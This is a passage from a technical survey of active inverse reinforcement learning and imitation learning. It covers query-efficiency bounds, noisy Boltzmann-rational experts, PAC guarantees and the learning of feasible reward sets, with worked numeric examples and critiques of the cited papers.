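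Hanneke (2025) settled the question in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* with an algorithm whose label count has a leading term of order dν²/ε², in line with the 2008 lower bound. For every set of candidates, this term is smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to ν, and it does not depend on the disagreement coefficient. For ν = 0.1, active learning needs about a tenth as many labels as passive learning, up to constants, even where a mellow learner would have to ask about everything.

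"Always" refers to the leading term, which dominates when ε is small compared with ν. When ν is close to zero, this term becomes negligible and the other terms determine how many labels are needed. Even with a perfect expert, a learner has to check all 100 rooms to find out whether one has a leak. The result is also about the number of labels in theory, and is not evidence that the algorithm is practical for choosing among rewards or that a robot with several actions would see the same saving.

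### When the agent can invent its own questions

Most of these results assume that the learner can ask only about states in a pool it has already drawn. An agent with a model of its environment can often ask about any state it can describe, which learning theorists call making a membership query. The vehicle that makes up pairs of routes for the expert to choose between does this. Each of its candidates is a halfspace, a rule that separates the two labels with a flat cut.

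*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) shows how much membership queries, which let a learner ask about any state, can reduce the number of questions. The states follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and a fraction p of them have the less common label. A learner restricted to a pool of m states needs order d/(p log m) labels, up to smaller factors, and can do much better only if the pool is exponentially large in d. With membership queries, order 1/p + d questions are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming that p is at least ε. For d = 100 and p = 0.01, these formulas give 10,000 labels for the pool, before dividing by log m, and 200 for membership queries.

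The difference comes from how often each learner has to search for examples of the rare label. Both must query roughly 1/p states to find the first one. In high dimensions, the states in a pool are nearly at right angles to each other, so the first rare example helps little in finding the next. The pool learner therefore has to repeat the search roughly d times. A learner with membership queries can construct new questions from a few rare examples, so it only has to search for those few.

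Their algorithm tolerates arbitrary noise, but it guarantees only an error of at most a constant times ν, plus ε, which is weaker than the agnostic guarantee used so far. If ν is 0.1 and the constant is 3, the learner may be wrong 30% of the time. The weaker target also lets the algorithm avoid the ν²/ε² bound. Membership queries cannot remove that bound for a user who wants ν + ε, because its proof doesn't restrict the learner to a pool and lets it ask about any state repeatedly. Diakonikolas and colleagues also cite a proof that reaching ν + ε with a halfspace is computationally hard, even with queries.

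They also warn against questions that are too unusual. With a perfect expert, a learner could find the rare label quickly by asking about points extremely far from the centre of the distribution. But a tiny amount of noise can make all these answers useless, because almost none of the states the learner cares about are that far out. Balcan and colleagues raised a related concern in 2006, that people find artificial examples hard to label.

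Two papers from 2026 study when membership queries help if the expert never errs. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares a pool learner with one that may ask about any point. For straight cuts in a plane, the pool learner can need order 1/ε labels, while the other needs only order log(1/ε). If the states lie along a curve, a cut can separate any one of them from the rest, as in the leaking-rooms problem. A learner that can ask about points off the curve can search by halving. For the cleaning robot with one unbroken stretch, asking about invented states doesn't help, because a very short stretch could be anywhere and no question outside it reveals where it is.

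The star number is infinite in both cases, so it no longer predicts whether exponential savings are possible. Wang and Dughmi propose a measure based on whether the learner can always find a question that removes a fixed share of the remaining candidates. They conjecture that this measure correctly predicts whether exponential savings are possible for infinite sets of candidates, and they leave noisy experts to future work.

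Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, asks when a learner can choose its questions from a pool of unlabelled states instead of inventing them. For cuts through the origin in n dimensions, a pool is enough if no such cut contains a positive share of the states and every range of directions, or its mirror image, has some chance of appearing. The learner then needs order n log³ n · log(n/(εδ)) labels, where δ is the allowed risk of failure, and this bound is the same for all distributions that meet the two conditions. However, the learner may have to search an enormous number of unlabelled states. In three or more dimensions, for any limit on that number set in advance, some distribution that meets both conditions forces the learner to ask for order 1/ε labels. An agent that can construct the states it needs avoids this search, if the expert can answer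 questions about them.

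## Experts whose mistakes depend on the stakes, and guarantees on the learned policy

The theorem for GBS-IRL allows for mistakes but ignores what they cost. An expert choosing between two equally good paths will probably answer less consistently than one standing next to a cliff. The Boltzmann-rational expert is the usual model of this behaviour. In state x, this expert names action a with probability

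P(a | x) = exp(β · Q(x, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(x, a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′, and Q(x, a) is the value of taking a and behaving optimally afterwards. The reliability coefficient β sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. At β = 0 the expert answers at random, and as β grows the answers approach those of an infallible expert.

With two actions whose values differ by D, the expert names the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)). The table gives this probability for β = 1. The last column shows how many fresh answers about one state the learner needs for the majority to be right at least 95% of the time.

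| Difference in value D | Expert names the better action | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 43 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,080 |

When the difference is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers.

This is awkward for an active learner, because candidates often disagree in the states where the expert is least reliable. Suppose a driver would pay a toll to save more than ten minutes. Every plausible reward implies that she should pay it to save an hour, so the learner gains nothing by asking about that case. The candidates disagree about savings of nine or eleven minutes, but the driver barely cares about these cases and answers almost at random. The corridor is an exception. With the dock in gap 12 and β = 1, the expert errs only 13% of the time in cell 12, right beside the dock, but 34% in cell 2, because discounting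 brings the values of the two actions closer together when the dock is far away.

### What the mistakes reveal

Mistakes also carry information that an infallible expert cannot give. For two actions, the formula implies

log(P(right)/P(left)) = β · (Q(right) − Q(left))

so the learner can work out how much better one action is from how often the expert names it. In cell 9, the expert says "right" 80% of the time. With β = 1, the difference in value is log 4, or about 1.39, which is what the robot loses by moving left.

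This can separate the dock reward from the penalty reward of the first section, even though the same actions are optimal under both. In cell 12, a Boltzmann-rational expert would say "right" 87% of the time under the dock reward and 73% under the penalty reward, so about 85 answers in that cell are enough to tell the two rewards apart with a 5% risk of error either way.

This works only if the learner knows β, because the answers depend on the product of β and D. A learner that assumes β = 1 when the true value is ½ will estimate the loss from each mistake at half its true value.

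### Aiming for a good enough policy

An agent can do its job well while ignoring many small differences in value, so the user can ask for a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC). The user sets an acceptable loss ε and an acceptable risk δ, and the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the optimum.

Suppose a delivery robot makes two separate choices, each between two routes. The better route is worth 2 more than the other in the first choice and 0.1 more in the second. The robot doesn't know which route is better in either case, so there are four candidate rewards. If β = 1, finding the right candidate takes more than 1,000 answers, nearly all of them about the second choice. If the user accepts a loss of 0.1, three answers about the first choice are enough for 95% confidence, and the robot can take either route in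 the second.

In Bayesian IRL, the probability in this criterion comes from the learner's posterior. A wrong prior or a wrong β can therefore make the learner report a guarantee that does not hold.

### PAC apprenticeship learning

Bajgar and colleagues (2025) designed the PAC-EIG rule for this criterion. The learner compares its action in each state with every alternative, and asks the question it expects to be most informative about whether its actions are correct, approximately correct or incorrect.

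Bajgar and colleagues show that choosing questions by how much they reveal about the policy's loss can fail. Suppose one action is worth 0. Of two others, one is worth 50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The action worth 0 has the highest average value, so a cautious agent takes it and loses 50 compared with the best action. The learner is already certain of this loss, so asking which action is worth 50 scores zero, although a reliable answer would let the agent gain 50. PAC-EIG avoids this failure because the learner is still uncertain how each alternative compares with its own action.

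The middle verdict, "approximately correct", matters for the proof because it guarantees a gap in value between "correct" and "not correct" actions, so the expert's answers about them must differ noticeably. With only two verdicts, an action just inside the acceptable loss and one just outside it would get different verdicts, even though the expert would answer almost identically about both.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, known transition probabilities, a known β and a prior over rewards. It does not require a finite set of candidate rewards. As long as no policy meets the PAC criterion, there is a state where one answer is expected to give at least

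δ · (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|X|)

units of information about the verdicts, measured with natural logarithms. The proof has three steps:

1. A policy that loses ε overall must make a choice in at least one state that loses (1 − γ)ε or more by itself. If every choice lost less, the discounted losses could not add up to ε.
2. If the risk of losing ε is above δ, at least one of the |X| states has a probability of δ/|X| or more of containing such a choice.
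3. The learner's action in that state is the one most likely to be optimal, so it is optimal with probability at least 1/|A|. It may therefore be optimal or clearly wrong, and the expert would answer differently in the two cases.

The learner starts with a limited amount of uncertainty about the verdicts, so it can gain this minimum only a limited number of times. For any prior, the expected number of questions is at most

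4 ln 3 · |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|X|² / (δ · (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²).

For small ε, this grows in proportion to 1/ε². It also grows with the square of the number of states and roughly the seventh power of the number of actions.

The bound is far from tight, and Bajgar and colleagues don't claim otherwise. One of their test environments was a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, β = 4 and a discount factor of 0.9. With ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about nine trillion questions, but in the experiments the visit-weighted version of PAC-EIG met this criterion by the 50th. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the learner cannot keep asking about one uninformative state forever, as the action-entropy rule did in the jail.

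Learning was much faster when fewer reward values were unknown. The grid with the jail had only three unknown values, while the random grids had one for every cell. On the jail grid, both PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG led to an optimal policy within ten trajectories in all 16 runs.

These tests favoured the method because Bajgar and colleagues drew the true rewards from the learner's prior and simulated an expert who followed the Boltzmann formula exactly. The computation was also slow for such small problems. On the 10 × 10 grid, sampling the posterior before each question took about five minutes on one processor thread.

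### Whether earlier theory assumed a perfect expert

Melo and Lopes proved their 2013 bound for an expert who makes mistakes. Bajgar and colleagues don't cite that paper, and their account of earlier work is wrong if taken literally. They state that all earlier theory on the sample complexity of IRL assumed a perfectly rational expert, and they present their guarantee as the first for active IRL with noisy demonstrations.

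The 2013 bound can also cover a Boltzmann-rational expert if the expert's error rate stays below a known limit in every state and the other conditions hold. In the corridor with β = 1, the expert errs 39% of the time in cell 2 if the dock is in gap 16. Because the bound depends on the worst state, it requires at least about 1,000 questions for a 5% risk of failure, compared with 58 at a constant error rate of 10%. The required number grows without limit as two actions approach a tie.

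The PAC theorem doesn't have this problem because it allows the learner to choose either of two nearly equal actions. It also requires neither the 1-neighborly condition nor a finite set of candidates. However, its bound is much larger in the corridor, at about 1.7 million questions for 16 equally likely docks, an acceptable loss of 1 and a risk of 5%. The claim to be first therefore holds only in a narrower form. Bajgar and colleagues appear to have been the first to bound the number of questions an active IRL learner needs for a PAC policy when the expert is Boltzmann-rational.

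### Active logistic regression

Logistic regression uses the same formula for answers as a Boltzmann-rational expert with two actions. It assumes that the probability of one answer is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a weighted sum of known features whose weights the learner has to find. The match is exact for the vehicle that chooses between two routes, because the difference in value between the routes is a weighted sum of their differences in features such as time and cost. In tasks with many steps, the match is only partial, because the value of an action also depends on the best later actions, which change with the reward.

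Zhou and colleagues, who ask each chosen question twice, describe their 2025 algorithm as near-polynomially competitive. Let k be the number of questions the best possible algorithm needs to reach half the target error ε with 99% confidence, whichever candidate is correct. A polynomially competitive algorithm needs at most a fixed power of k questions. Theirs is "nearly" competitive in this sense because its bound also includes some logarithmic factors and a factor of d², where d is the number of features. If the best algorithm needs about log(1/ε) questions, theirs needs at most a power of log(1/ε), apart from the factor d², and so keeps the exponential advantage over asking about randomly chosen states.

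The guarantee is of little use for estimating actual numbers, because the proof gives a factor of k³². Even for k = 2, this factor exceeds four billion. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the true power is 2 or even 1. The theorem also allows an error of up to 17 times the target and a 30% risk of failure, although repeated runs can reduce the risk in exchange for a larger error. The algorithm also needs k in advance to set the length of its run.

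Error here means the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and true answer probabilities. If the learner predicts "right" with probability 0.52 and the true probability is 0.48, it picks the wrong action, but the error in that state is only 0.04. So confusing two nearly equal actions incurs only a small penalty, as in the PAC criterion.

Mellow learning is hard to apply to candidates that give probabilities. Two candidates will usually predict slightly different probabilities in every state, so a learner that asked wherever they differed would ask about almost every state. Zhou and colleagues instead score each question by how far the candidates' predictions are from their average. When most of the weight is on a cluster of similar candidates, this score may not identify a useful question, so their algorithm compares candidates that are at least a minimum distance apart.

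A simpler version asks each question once and doesn't have the guarantee. On artificial data with 100 features, it reached 82.5% accuracy on the training data after 601 labels, while random labelling needed 961. On a dataset of musk molecules, it reached 92.5% after 249 labels, while random labelling needed 676. These savings are useful but far from exponential.

### Does the agent need a reward at all?

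In a fixed environment, the reward matters only because it determines which actions are best. An imitation learner searches for a policy directly, without estimating the reward, so it doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a policy to recorded demonstrations. One small mistake can take the agent into states the demonstrations never covered, where it makes more mistakes. In DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, the agent follows its own policy and the expert labels every state it visits. The agent therefore learns to recover from its mistakes, but the expert has to answer a great many questions.

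*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of questions and allowed for noisy answers. Its algorithm, RAVIOLI, predicts how likely the expert is to name each action and takes the most likely one. It asks for a label only if another model that fits the earlier answers might favour a different action. RAVIOLI is therefore a mellow learner that encounters states through its own actions.

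The number of questions depends on the expert's margin, the difference in probability between the expert's two most likely answers. For the Boltzmann-rational expert in the corridor, the margin is 0.74 in cell 12, while actions that differ in value by 0.1 have a margin of only 0.05. If the margin is above m in every state that a noise-free expert would visit, RAVIOLI needs at most about

H² · E · log N / m²

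questions in total, however many times the agent repeats the task. Here H is the number of steps in the task, N is the number of candidate models for each step, and smaller logarithmic factors are left out. E is the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of states in a row that can each bring a surprise despite all the earlier answers. It is of order d for linear models with d features, but close to N for problems like the leaking rooms. Sekhari and colleagues proved that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

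The bound depends on the margin only along the path of the noise-free expert. This matters because a human driver may be sure what to do on a normal trip but much less sure in an emergency that only a bad driver would cause. Until its first mistake on a run, the agent visits the same states as the noise-free expert. After that mistake, it can ask at most H questions before the run ends. The proof therefore only has to limit the number of first mistakes, which all happen in states where the expert has a clear preference.

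Noise makes recorded demonstrations far less useful. Suppose a task requires 20 correct moves in a row, and the expert gets each one right 62.5% of the time (a margin of ¼). Only about one demonstration in 12,000 completes the task. An interactive learner can ask about the first move until it is confident, make that move, and go on to the next. Sekhari and colleagues proved that for some tasks, any learner limited to noisy demonstrations needs on the order of 2^H of them. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, RAVIOLI matched learners that asked about every state while asking far fewer questions.

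### Paying for one answer at a time

Interaction helps less when the expert never errs. Earlier work had shown that if the cost is the number of whole trajectories the expert labels, interactive methods cannot improve on behaviour cloning in general. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted single states instead. In their algorithm, STAGGER, the agent runs its current policy, picks one visited state at random, asks the expert about it, and updates the policy. With B candidate policies, including the expert's, the loss after n answers is at most

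μ · H · (log B + 2 log(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The recovery cost μ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a total reward of up to 100 and 1,000 candidate policies, and one mistake lowers the total reward by at most μ = 1 if the expert then takes over. To reduce the loss to 1 with 95% confidence, STAGGER needs about 12,900 answers. The bound for behaviour cloning gives about 690 demonstrations, or 690,000 labelled states, before constants and logarithmic factors. STAGGER's advantage disappears if one mistake can ruin the whole run, since μ is then as large as the total reward. It also shrinks if an expert takes longer to answer an isolated question than to produce one step of a demonstration.

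STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels on several of four simulated robot tasks, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Li and Zhang also describe a version that uses recorded demonstrations to discard policies before querying the expert. STAGGER queries the expert in every run, even if it could infer the answer. If the expert never made mistakes and each queried state split the remaining policies evenly, halving would find the right one of 1,000 policies in ten questions.

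*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a learner that asks only about states unlike those it has seen before. This avoids many repeated questions, but the learner may still ask about unfamiliar states where it could already infer the correct action. In the corridor, if an infallible expert says "left" in cell 9, that answer also determines the correct action in cells 10 to 17, even if the robot has never visited them.

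Many imitation learners try to reproduce all of the expert's choices, including arbitrary ones between equally good actions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes a value-based learner that tries only to match the expert's return. This goal is close to the PAC aim, except that the standard is the expert's performance and not the optimum. In the paper's experiments, the interactive version of the learner could learn with smaller networks.

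### What is lost without a reward

A set of rewards can greatly shorten the list of policies an imitation learner has to search. In the corridor, assuming a single dock cuts the list from 131,072 policies to 16, which lowers log B in Li and Zhang's bound from 11.8 to 2.8. A designer can supply the shorter list without having the agent learn a reward, but needs a model of the environment to work out which policies belong on it.

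The greater loss comes when the environment changes. If a new passage turns the corridor into a ring, as in the first section, an agent that has identified the dock can plan the shorter route by itself, but one that has only copied the expert's 17 actions has to ask the expert again.

However, learning a reward does not guarantee this, as the penalty reward showed. A Boltzmann-rational expert's mistakes could rule out that reward, but they still leave a potential undetermined. If the agent stores its reward as a number for each state and action, the unknown potential can distort the value of any move whose effect has changed, such as "left" in cell 1.

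## Asking questions in an environment that is not yet known

GBS-IRL and PAC-EIG both require a model of what every action does in every state before they can choose a question. An agent in an unfamiliar building has no such model. It has to learn the effects of its actions by trying them, and it can ask the expert only about places it has reached. A question about a distant room therefore requires the steps to get there as well as the expert's time.

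The expert's answers are also harder to interpret in an unknown environment. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an expert who recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The expert may prefer the treasure but know that it is hard to reach. Suppose the carrot path always succeeds and the treasure path succeeds with probability 0.2. The recommendation then shows only that the treasure is worth at most five times as much as the carrot. A learner that assumes both paths always succeed would wrongly conclude that the carrot is worth at least as much as the treasure.

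### The set of rewards that explain the expert

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, analysed how such errors arise. They do not try to pick out one reward. Their learner estimates the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. This is nearly the same as the class of indistinguishable rewards in the first section, but it also includes rewards under which other actions tie with the expert's, such as a reward of zero everywhere. With these ties included, the condition from the first section can be written as

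r(x, a) = V(x) − γ · Σ P(y | x, a) · V(y) − ζ(x, a)

where V(x), the earlier Ψ(x), is the value of state x to the expert. The new term ζ(x, a) is the value lost by taking action a there once, which is zero for the expert's own actions and zero or more for the others.

The transition probabilities P appear in the formula, so an error in estimating them causes an error in the inferred reward. Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.8, the learner estimates 0.7, and success leads to a state worth 10 more than failure. With γ = 0.9, the inferred reward is off by 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. The learner can also be wrong about which actions the expert takes, but one answer per state removes this error if the expert always gives the same correct answer in a given state, as Metelli and colleagues assume. The error in P shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials.

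Their learner doesn't have to walk anywhere. It has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, and it can ask the expert about any state. If it samples every state and action equally often, it needs at most on the order of

γ²R²|X||A| / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²)

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here R is the largest reward, γ′ is the discount factor in the environment where the agent will use the reward, and ε is the allowed error in the value of an action there. For the 17-cell corridor with both discount factors at 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 1, this is about 275,000 samples, but the expert has to give only 17 different answers. The bound is therefore almost entirely about the cost of learning the environment.

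Metelli and colleagues describe their result as, to their knowledge, the first sample-complexity result for IRL, but this overlooks the 2013 bound for GBS-IRL. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) credits them more narrowly with the first upper bound on the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set.

They also assume that every reward that explains the expert's behavior in the original environment would explain it in the new one. This assumption fails when the corridor becomes a ring, as the example of the penalty reward showed. The guarantee therefore covers only transfers where the ambiguity of the reward does no harm.

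The other algorithm, TRAVEL, concentrates its samples on the states and actions that matter most for good policies in the new environment. On a chain of six states with ten actions, it needed less than half as many samples as uniform sampling to reach near-optimal performance, although uniform sampling seemed to do better when samples were few.

### AceIRL: exploring in order to ask

In 2022, Lindner and colleagues introduced AceIRL, an algorithm that does not need a generative model. The agent begins every episode in the same state and takes H steps. At each step it sees the result of its action and learns what the expert would have done there.

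The theory assumes that the expert always acts optimally, though the expert may choose at random between equally good actions. The learner treats every action it sees the expert take as optimal, so one mistake would exclude the true reward from the estimated set. Bajgar and colleagues had this kind of theory in mind when they wrote that earlier bounds assumed a perfectly rational expert.

AceIRL tracks how uncertain the reward of each action still is. If the agent has tried action a in state x at step h a total of n times, the uncertainty is

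C(x, a, h) = (H − h) · R · min(1, 2√(2L/n)), where L = log(24|X||A|Hn²/δ)

and δ is the allowed risk of failure. The formula is cautious. In the corridor with H = 10 and δ = 0.05, the agent needs about 180 tries of the same action in the same cell at the same step before the uncertainty falls below its maximum. (Lindner and colleagues state that C limits the difference between any true feasible reward and any estimated one. That can't be right, since even a perfectly known feasible set contains rewards that are far apart, but it can hold for suitably matched pairs.)

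An error in one reward also affects the value of every action that leads to it. AceIRL therefore adds up the uncertainty along the agent's possible paths:

E(x, a, h) = min{(H − h)R, C(x, a, h) + Σ P̂(y | x, a) · max E(y, a′, h + 1)}

P̂ is the estimated transition probability, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Apart from the upper limit, this is the equation for Q(x, a) from the first section with uncertainty in place of reward, so the agent can use an ordinary planning method to find the policy that leads it to the most uncertain places. This simple version is called AceIRL Greedy, and it stops when the largest E in the starting state is at most ε/4.

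The full algorithm improves on this in two ways. First, it predicts how much uncertainty will remain after the next batch of episodes by adding the expected number of new visits to n. Without this prediction, a greedy agent that updates its plan only every 50 episodes may take the same path 50 times when ten would have been enough. Second, it ignores uncertainty that affects only bad policies by considering only policies whose value under the current estimated reward is close to the best. This requires solving a convex optimisation problem before each batch.

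Both versions need at most on the order of

H⁵R²|X||A|/ε²

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Lindner and colleagues obtain the same bound for uniform sampling with a generative model, so in the worst case their guarantee is no weaker for an agent that has to walk. For the corridor with H = 10 and R = ε = 1, the formula gives 3.4 million.

The full algorithm has another bound, which is smaller by a factor of H · g²/ε₀². Here g is the smallest loss from a suboptimal action, and ε₀ is the accuracy after the next-to-last batch. (The printed definition of g takes the minimum over all actions, including optimal ones, which would make g zero.) The agent can therefore finish sooner if it updates its plan often and the best action is clearly better than the others.

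With probability at least 1 − δ, every true feasible reward then has a counterpart in the estimated set whose optimal policy loses at most ε from the starting state, and the same holds in the other direction. This guarantee is about performance in the environment the agent has explored. If the user wanted only good performance there, the agent could follow this infallible expert's recommendation at each step and perform optimally from the first episode. Exploring is worthwhile only if the user needs the reward itself, and the theorem does not cover using that reward in a different environment.

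Lindner and colleagues tested AceIRL with a simulated expert who always gave the same optimal answer. They counted the samples each method needed until the learned policy gave up less than 40% of the difference between the best and worst policies. The averages over 50 runs were:

| Environment | Uniform, any state | TRAVEL, any state | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
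| Four Paths | 1,900 | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 76 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random environments | 22 | 27 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

In Four Paths, each path has its own randomly drawn transition probabilities, and only one path leads to a reward. AceIRL needed 40% fewer samples than random exploration there and about half as many in Double Chain, but more than five times as many as uniform sampling with a generative model. The worst-case bounds are equal, so they don't reflect the extra samples needed to reach states by moving through the environment. In the gridworld and the random environments, exploring carefully made almost no difference. With 200 episodes per batch instead of 50, AceIRL needed 16,160 samples in Four Paths, not much better than random exploration.

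### Lower bounds

In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) proved an early lower bound on how much data any learner needs. For tasks with n states and two actions, a learner needs at least on the order of n log n trajectories to identify a reward from a finite set.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound for the whole feasible set. The learner has to find a set in which every true feasible reward has a counterpart that differs by at most ε in every state, action and step, and the reverse. Even if it already knows the expert's policy, it needs at least on the order of

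H³|X||A|(log(1/δ) + |X|)/ε²

samples in the hardest environments, where the transition probabilities can change from step to step. If they stay the same, H³ becomes H². With 17 states, two actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the exact formula gives about 29,000 samples.

The proof uses an expert who always takes the same action. Every action seems to lead to a good or a bad outcome with equal probability, but one that the expert doesn't take makes the good outcome slightly more likely. The expert's choice then makes sense only if the chosen action earns enough extra reward to compensate. The learner has to try each action many times to detect the small difference, and asking the expert doesn't help, because the learner already knows the answer. The additional factor of |X| comes from environments where an action slightly changes the chances of reaching many states at once.

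Uniform sampling with a generative model matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so no active strategy can do much better in the worst case. Methods such as TRAVEL can save many samples only in easier environments.

AceIRL's bound has only one factor of |X|, but it is consistent with this result because, as Metelli and colleagues explain, AceIRL solves an easier problem. Its analysis compares one reference pair of rewards at a time, whereas theirs must cover the worst choice of reward. They also object that AceIRL may return rewards outside the allowed range. The power of H is higher because an error of ε in every reward can add up to about Hε over an episode. A user who wants a total loss below ε therefore needs rewards accurate to about ε/H, which turns H³ into H⁵.

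Active learning with known transitions depends on restricting the set of candidate rewards, which saves questions. The same work contains a warning that, when transitions are uncertain, this restriction can turn a small error about the environment into a large one about the goal. Suppose an action leads to room 1 with probability 0.51 and to room 2 otherwise, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. If rewards may depend only on the room, an expert who chooses the first action must value room 1 at least as much as room 2. A learner that estimates 0.49 instead of 0.51 draws the opposite conclusion. Without the restriction, the learner could explain the choice by a tiny reward for the action itself, and its set of feasible rewards would change only slightly.

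### Exploring first and asking for judgements later

AceIRL consults the expert at every step. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2022) separate exploration from questioning, so the expert isn't needed until the agent knows the environment. Their agent explores without a reward and records the states and actions it encounters. It then picks a few of these state-action pairs and asks the expert to judge each as "good" or "bad". From the answers, it infers a reward of 1 or 0 for each pair and plans a policy.

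Kong and Yang assume that the expert's noise is bounded, meaning that each judgement is correct with probability greater than ½ + Δ for some Δ above zero. If the expert is right at least 80% of the time, Δ is about 0.3. The noise must be drawn afresh for each judgement, and the learner's set of response models must include the correct one, which gives the expert's true probability of answering "good" for each pair.

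For each pair in its records, the learner looks for two response models that nearly agree on all the pairs it has chosen so far but differ as much as possible on this one. It selects the pair with the largest difference. Because this rule doesn't use the answers, the learner can send the expert all its questions in one batch. This is convenient for the expert, but the learner can no longer use one answer to choose the next question, which it did when it located the dock by halving.

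The number of judgements is at most on the order of

H · dim²/Δ²

ignoring logarithmic factors, where dim measures the complexity of the set of response models. For linear models, dim is about the number of features. With ten steps, five features and Δ = 0.3, the formula gives about 2,800 judgements. Reducing Δ to 0.05 raises this to 100,000.

The bound does not depend on how complicated the transitions are or on ε, the allowed loss of the final policy. Once the agent has the correct reward for every pair in its records, only further exploration can improve the policy. With a finite number of states, the agent needs on the order of H⁴|X||A|/ε² episodes for small ε, so reducing the allowed loss takes more exploration but no more of the expert's time. The agent can also reuse its records for a new task in the same environment and ask only about the new reward.

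These savings again depend on a restricted set of candidates. If the rewards in the corridor were unrelated, dim would be 34, one for each combination of cell and action, and the formula would give about 128,000 judgements for ten steps and Δ = 0.3. Asking about each of the 340 combinations of cell, action and step 29 times and taking the majority answer would require only about 9,900 judgements, with just under a 5% chance of any error.

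In simulations with a linear reward, Kong and Yang's learner needed about 70 judgements to reduce the policy's loss to 0.02, while a learner that did not choose its questions needed about 200. With Δ = 0.05, their learner reached a loss of 0.01 after about 150 judgements and 2,000 steps in the environment. These results support choosing questions actively and treating judgements separately from environment steps, though only in a small artificial task.

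A human expert might misunderstand the question. Kong and Yang's theorem requires the expert to judge the immediate reward, and in the corridor the robot earns a reward only when it passes through the dock. An expert who calls every move towards the dock "good" would instead teach the robot the penalty reward from the first section with 1 added at each step, and that reward fails in the ring.

| Work | What the learner may query | Noise allowed | Guarantee |
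|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | transitions and the expert's action in any state | none; the expert always gives the same optimal answer | accurate feasible rewards for a known target environment, if its feasible set includes the original one |
| Lindner and colleagues, 2022 | the expert's action in states the agent reaches | no mistakes, but random choice between equally good actions | feasible rewards whose policies lose at most ε in the same environment |
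| Kong and Yang, 2022 | "good" or "bad" for state-action pairs found by exploring | fresh mistakes, with probability below ½ − Δ | a policy that loses at most ε, with a number of judgements that does not depend on ε |

### Large environments and imperfect experts

All the bounds for the feasible set grow with the number of states, and a driving task can have infinitely many. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that no learner can estimate the feasible set efficiently in large environments without further assumptions, even if rewards and transitions are linear combinations of d known features.

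They propose an easier task than describing the whole set. The learner judges any reward it is given by how much less the expert's policy would earn under it than the best policy would. If the best policy would earn 10 and the expert's would earn 9.5, the loss is 0.5. A user who believes the expert is perfect would reject this reward, but one who thinks the expert may lose up to 1 would keep it. In the linear case, their algorithm, CATY-IRL, needs on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples of the environment, regardless of the number of states.

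*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) presents an earlier version of the algorithm that covers only optimal experts. The 2025 version handles suboptimal experts with a number of samples of the same order. However, the user has to know bounds on how much the expert loses by acting suboptimally. Wider bounds leave more rewards compatible with the expert's behavior, so a less reliable expert makes the conclusion less precise.

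None of this removes the ambiguity about the reward that remains even when the learner knows one environment perfectly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environment in which the expert demonstrates the task. In a driving simulator, for example, changing the road conditions takes few resources compared with an expert's time. For the robot, a demonstration in the ring would give information about the reward that no number of answers in the closed corridor could.

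Their learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least about. After n rounds, the largest loss in any of these environments is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of environments. The loss shrinks this fast because it grows only with the square of the error in the reward. The same rate applies in an environment outside this set, but a bias may remain that further demonstrations cannot remove. In experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

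The theorem assumes a reward that is linear in known features and an expert who, much like the Boltzmann-rational one, errs more often when less is at stake. The learner must know how reliable this expert is, although Villin and colleagues show that a wrong assumption about reliability adds only an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. The learner also needs the transition probabilities of every environment on the list to compute the most informative one, so an agent in an unfamiliar building would have to explore before using the method.

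## Asking for comparisons between behaviours

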